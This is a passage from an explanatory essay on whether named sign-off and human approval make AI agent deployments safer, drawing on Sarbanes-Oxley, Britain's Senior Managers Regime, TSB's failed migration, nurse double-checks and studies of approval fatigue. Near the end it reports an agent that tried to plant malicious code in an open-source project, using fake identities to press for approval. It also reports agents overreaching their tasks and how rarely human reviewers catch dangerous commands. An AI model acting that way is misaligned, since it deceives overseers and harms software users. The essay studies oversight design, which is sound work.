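A better question, though a harder one to answer, is whether the accounts improved afterwards. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can harm a company even when the signed report is accurate. Similarly, a manager who must certify the refund agent's score on old tickets could have engineers tune the agent to those tickets.

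It is also impossible to say how much of the change the signatures caused. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the other work auditors could sell to their clients, and required a separate assessment of financial controls. The Act took effect just after two huge scandals, when boards and auditors would probably have been more careful anyway. All listed companies had to certify, so there was no comparison group of similar American companies that got the other reforms without the signatures.

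The first chief executive whom prosecutors tried under the certification rule was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals with a fraud of about $2.7 billion in its accounts. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part, and one of them, Weston Smith, admitted certifying accounts that he knew were false. Scrushy's defence was that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 counts. (A judge in a later civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.)

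Smith's certificate shows that the threat of prison doesn't always stop someone from signing a false statement. Scrushy's acquittal points to a weakness in the rule itself. If signing a false statement is a crime only when the executive knows it is false, then knowing less makes the executive safer from conviction.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British law deals with ignorance more directly. A parliamentary commission concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business follows the rules. A manager can break that duty without lying or knowing that anything is wrong.

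The main official assessment is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and insurers and helps to run the regime. About 95% of the firms and senior managers who answered the authority's survey said the regime had changed behaviour for the better.

The respondents were answering their own regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which acknowledged the difficulty and advised "a degree of caution". Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the authority regulates. But a larger survey would still have been biased, because few managers will tell a regulator that its rules have had no effect on them.

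Other measures in the evaluation are less flattering or harder to read:

- In an independent survey of bank and building society staff, 66% agreed in 2019 that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The figure had been 58% in 2016. The survey covered a widening group of staff, and it had no comparison with firms outside the regime.
- Firms cut managers' bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the data didn't show that the regime had added to this.
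- In about four and a half years, firms reported disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking conduct rules only 16 times. There are about 7,850 senior management roles. Either managers behave very well or firms rarely report them.
- The authority had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and 16 investigations were still running.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which shares the regime, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Such counts show that managers face a real threat of investigation, but not whether the threat improves their decisions. Very few cases could mean either that the regime works perfectly or that nobody enforces it.

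In Britain, firms must currently certify every year that employees below the top level who could do serious harm are still fit for their jobs. In April 2026 the Treasury confirmed that it would remove this requirement from the main legislation, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports. On 22 October the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority expects its proposals to cut the regime's yearly compliance cost by £229.9 million, or about 53%.

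For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of asking for approval first. Firms would still have to check that their staff are competent, and senior managers would keep their personal duties. The Financial Conduct Authority concedes that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that firms could appoint unsuitable people. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027.

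The annual certificate concerns a person's fitness, not a computer system, but it is triggered by the calendar, as the shop's check on its refund agent is. The regulators want to drop the yearly signature but keep the liability. They have estimated the signature's cost much more precisely than anyone has measured what it prevents.

### TSB's failed migration

One case under this regime closely resembles the position of someone who signs for a rented AI model. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and would run it. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with whom TSB had no contract.

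Each senior executive had to attest in writing that their part of the bank was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, added a paragraph about SABIS to his. The dates come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023).

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it feels "comfortable" about being ready by 19 April. Some tests are unfinished, and one of four critical suppliers has not yet confirmed that it is ready |
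| 10 April | The last supplier confirms, on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
| 17 April | SABIS's remaining tests are complete. Abarca signs his attestation |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memo that includes the attestation but not SABIS's letter |
| 20–22 April | TSB moves its customers to the new platform |

Abarca's paragraph stated that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed it would meet its obligations. It ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," but did not explain why.

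Online, telephone, mobile and branch banking systems began to fail almost immediately. The failures affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. TSB had practically no way to return to the old platform because it would soon shut down.

The Prudential Regulation Authority did not accept the supplier's letter as a good enough basis for the attestation. The letter and the confirmations behind it were to some extent statements of good intention, when Abarca needed facts about work already done. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations listed tasks or tests still to finish. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined those confirmations critically, and he didn't ask for an updated letter before he signed. The suppliers' contracts followed the regulator's rules, but that wasn't enough either, because a contract that requires good work doesn't show that anybody has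 done it.

TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had run into problems. Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS in light of these warnings. He knew the supplier well, having run its Spanish arm until he joined TSB in 2015. The regulator didn't suggest that this had biased him, but it insisted that a supplier from the same corporate group needs as careful an assessment as any other.

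The authority set his fine at 15% of a year's income:

- £777,357 × 0.15 ≈ £116,600
- £116,600 less 30% for settling early = £81,620

The authority did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He would have faced no case under the American rule about knowingly false certificates. The authority had also fined TSB £18.9 million, after a discount, in December 2022.

This case strongly supports sceptics of named sign-off. A senior, well-paid and qualified person signed under a law that made him personally liable, and the board relied on his signature. The migration still failed, and the fine came five years later.

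There are also arguments in favor of a personal signature. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the original migration date of November 2017, so he was evidently able to delay a launch. Regulators publish notices about failures, not about launches that a careful signer stopped, so a collection of such cases will always make signatures look worse than they are. And because there was a named attestation, the authority could compare what Abarca had written with the letter he had relied on and show other executives exactly what was missing.

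The shop's manager could receive a similar letter, in which the developer says it is confident that by the end of the month its new model will handle forged receipts as well as the old one. The manager should wait until then, ask for the results and the exact model version, and have the shop's engineers repeat some of the tests. The head of finance risk should see the letter itself, with its caveats. If the new model has already made mistakes in a small trial, someone should explain them before anybody signs.

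### When a signature is likely to help

None of these studies involved people approving AI agents, so any advice for the shop is inferred from how students, pilots, forecasters and bankers behaved. The inference is strongest on timing and audience, where the evidence comes from randomised experiments, and weakest on penalties, where it comes from a few prosecutions and a regulator's survey.

On that evidence, a signature is most likely to improve a decision if the signer knows from the start that an informed person with no stake in the launch will ask how they reached it. The shop could easily arrange this by telling the manager and the head of finance risk, when design work begins, that an auditor will question them for half an hour before the agent goes live. The auditor would ask which results they had checked themselves, what they had taken on trust from the developer, and what would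 have made them refuse to sign. A signer who has read only the summary will find those questions hard to answer, and will know that weeks before the interview.

The signers also need time and access to check, and the power to delay. Without those, expecting to be questioned can only make them anxious or defensive. The penalty should cover carelessness as well as lying, because otherwise signers are safest if they avoid finding out about problems. It needn't be ruinous, since the worst that people faced in the experiments that improved their judgement was an awkward conversation.

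Researchers could test this on AI approvals without waiting for real failures. They could give managers the same file on a fictional agent, with a serious fault hidden in the test results, and tell a random half that they must sign the decision and then defend it to an expert. If 50% of the non-signers and 65% of the signers found the fault, a study with about 340 managers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A third group that signed but expected no questions would show whether signing has an effect by itself.

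## How sign-off can spread or misplace blame

Requiring a signature can make the signer more careful, but other people may check less as a result. In diffusion, several people sign and each relies on the others. For example, the customer service manager might approve the refund agent without studying the tests because the head of finance risk will look at them too, while the head of finance risk assumes that the manager already has. The agent then pays out thousands of dollars on forged receipts. In misplacement, the blame falls on someone who had little control, such as a clerk whom the shop dismisses for approving a large refund on a screen that didn't show the receipt. In rubber-stamping, people approve so many requests that they stop examining them.

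A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. If the shop responds to careless approvals by adding a third signature, each signer has one more person to rely on.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming either whoever is in charge or the whole group, and Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility.

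Thompson preferred to judge each official's personal responsibility by asking whether their conduct helped to cause the result and whether they acted voluntarily. Officials can offer excuses on either point. The shop's manager might say on the first that the agent would have gone live anyway, and on the second that nobody told them about the forged receipts.

Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), focusing on complex organisations. An AI agent involves many hands even at a small shop, because one company trains the model, another changes the payment tool, and the shop's engineers choose the tests. A named sign-off decides in advance who will have to answer questions. It doesn't make the signer the cause of a failure, so by Thompson's tests the shop would still have to find out what the signer did and knew.

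### Whether a second signature catches more faults

A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses, but how much depends on whether the second reviewer really checks. In this illustrative calculation, each reviewer working alone misses 20% of faults:

- One reviewer misses 20%.
- Two independent reviewers both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.
- If the second reviewer copies the first in 80% of cases and checks independently in the rest, they both miss 0.20 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 16.8%, or about 17%.

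When the second reviewer copies the first's decision, four-fifths of the benefit of a second review is lost, although the form still shows two signatures. Reviewers may also check less carefully because they know someone else will check. If each missed 45% of faults instead of 20%, two independent reviewers would together miss about 20%, no better than one careful reviewer.

Hospitals have tested this on a large scale, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in one hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses:

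| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently of each other | 36 | 1.0% |
| Shared information that could influence the second nurse | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Did an incomplete second check, or none | 231 | 6.5% |

When the rules required a double-check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study can't exclude a moderate benefit. Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a second nurse pays more attention when a colleague asks for a check than when a rule requires one, or perhaps careful nurses ask for more checks and also make fewer errors.

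The nurses almost never checked independently, so the study provides little evidence on whether independent checks work. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes a later trial in which her team planted errors in simulated doses. Nurses working alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. Experienced nurses accounted for the improvement. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs did no better than individuals.

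If a nurse working alone misses 34% of errors, two equally good nurses checking independently should together miss only about 12% (0.34 × 0.34), but the pairs missed 22%. Westbrook attributes the gap to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task. Some errors may also be hard for anyone to spot, in which case two honest reviewers will often miss the same one.

Other studies of double-checking have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. In a simulation summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), double-checks found more errors than single checks.

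Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double-checks, partly because each one took an average of 6.4 minutes. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, defends selective double-checks. Both positions allow a second check when someone has a reason to want one. That suits the shop, which approves few agents and so has time for a slow, independent check of the tests that matter most.

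### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the people who operate automated systems can take the blame when a system fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water, and the indirect one they relied on was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

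In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped once the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

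Elish's third case is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges were possible against the safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash.

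The people at the controls did make mistakes in at least the first two cases, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects to explanations that stop with them. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned. So after a failure, the shop should examine the model, the tools and the tests before it names anyone as the cause.

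A manager who signs for an agent has advantages these operators lacked. The manager can spend weeks asking questions, while the Air France pilots had about four minutes. The term "crumple zone" doesn't fit a manager who ignores a failed test. It fits better when the shop blames a signer for something nobody disclosed, or blames someone who never approved the dangerous change, as happened to the pilot prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX.

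### When approval becomes routine

Governments often promise that a person will check an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. People tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. For example, American judges frequently detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing.

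Green argues that policies that require a human check can do harm even when officials follow them, because the promise of that check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. The person who checks the system then takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him incorrectly. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use or sell the system.

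Green is writing about people who check individual decisions, like the clerk who approves large refunds. But he also wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and to win public approval before they use it. A public body could still treat that as paperwork, but its leaders would find it harder to blame a clerk for a system they had defended in public. He also cites an exception to his general finding, a child welfare service in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

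In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command during each coding session.

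| Who or what checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The testers, overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| The testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| The testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

These results, reported by the software vendor Hyrax, suggest that reviewers do worse when they are tired. But even fresh reviewers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, so rest alone wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many customers, so it had a reason to choose a comparison that favoured the classifier.

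People did better in another experiment, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to answer an agent's requests approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond its task (40%).

Approval prompts can also hide what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

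A long run of approvals is weak evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. If a shop's agent needs staff approval for refunds above $50, the manager shouldn't raise that limit just because staff have approved the last 500 requests. As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues, an agent whose reviewers approve everything has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. If staff approve every refund without looking, the agent is in effect already issuing refunds above $50 on its own.

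All these figures concern single actions. Someone who signs for a whole agent once a year is unlikely to tire in the same way, and there is slight evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or may find more in them to disagree with. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is theoretical or based on artificial tasks, so no one can yet say how carefully managers read before they approve an agent.

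A person who gives an agent few approvals may still supervise it closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without asking for approval, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong.

### Why defenders still want a name

Supporters of named sign-off can accept all this evidence and still argue that, without a named signer, people could have doubts about the agent without anyone having the job of stopping it. A worried engineer at the shop needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs a clear duty to act. Named sign-off also makes Thompson's tests easier to apply, because a manager who had a duty to check can't easily plead ignorance.

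Human reviewers do sometimes stop an agent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that an agent it was testing had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent had used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused the code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware.

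The maintainer had the authority to refuse and heard from someone outside the approval process. A rule that counted endorsements would have favoured the agent, which could invent any number of supporters. The outcome supports the case for a human reviewer, but one refusal doesn't show how many bad contributions other reviewers accept. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

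### Remedies

Asking people for approval less often can reduce fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people the irreversible or unfamiliar ones. The rules need testing, though. In the experiment on overreaching agents, some of an early sample of 94 participants wrote their own permission rules in advance, and those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than answering prompts did. A safer way to ask less often is to drop requests that involve no new power, as a client does when it asks again only about tool updates that let an agent do more.

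Responsibility is less likely to become diffuse if the form makes clear that the test engineer, the manager and the head of finance risk are answering different questions, so that none of them can assume a colleague has covered their part. The questions could still miss a risk, such as an agent that gives away discount codes, so the head of finance risk should also have to answer for anything the other questions leave out.

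Giving reviewers separate questions doesn't provide a second check on the same fact. Where the shop wants one, such as on the forged receipts, the second reviewer should see the agent's original answers before the first reviewer's verdict. The hospital rules also called for independent checks, but the nurses almost never did them, so the shop shouldn't rely on an instruction. Its approval software could hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded one. Even then, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently and attentively.

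An engineer who disagrees should be able to write the objection on the form, and both owners should have to answer it before they sign. OpenAI's testers felt that its flattering model was slightly off, and if they had objected in writing, someone might have had to explain why that didn't matter. Staff could object to everything to protect themselves, but requiring them to state what evidence would settle each objection could discourage that.

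Signers also need to be able to refuse safely. If the sales director can replace a reluctant manager with a willing one, the shop will get its signature without improving the agent. A rule like the one protecting Britain's military duty holders would help, and the shop could also avoid tying signers' bonuses to launch dates. No experiment described here tested these protections on AI approvals, and they could make it too easy to block a useful agent. A refusal should therefore come with reasons and a date for another decision.

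Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad cases to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. At the shop, engineers could add 20 fake requests for large refunds with forged receipts, and have the payment system block any that staff approve. If staff caught 16, their measured catch rate would be 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The shop would also need to count the honest requests that staff refused, because someone who rejects everything would catch every fake.

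The test works only for faults the engineers have thought of, and a yearly approval is too infrequent to measure anyone's performance. The shop could instead give the two owners a practice file in which one test report comes from the wrong model version and see whether they notice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a request. Review time alone can mislead, since an expert may spot a forgery in seconds and a distracted clerk may leave the screen open for an hour.

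The company should remain liable whatever happens to the signer. Suppose better tests would cost the shop $20,000 and save its customers $50,000. If the shop could pass the whole loss to the manager, who could never pay it, the shop would save $20,000 by skipping the tests and its customers would lose $50,000. If the shop has to compensate its customers, the tests are worth buying. After TSB's failed migration, British regulators fined both the bank and the executive who had signed.

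The manager's own penalty should depend on what the manager checked and was able to change. If the developer hid a fault in the model, the shop would still owe its customers their money. It could try to recover the loss from the developer, but only if their contract allows this. A signer who can refuse to approve the agent without such a contract is best placed to insist on one.
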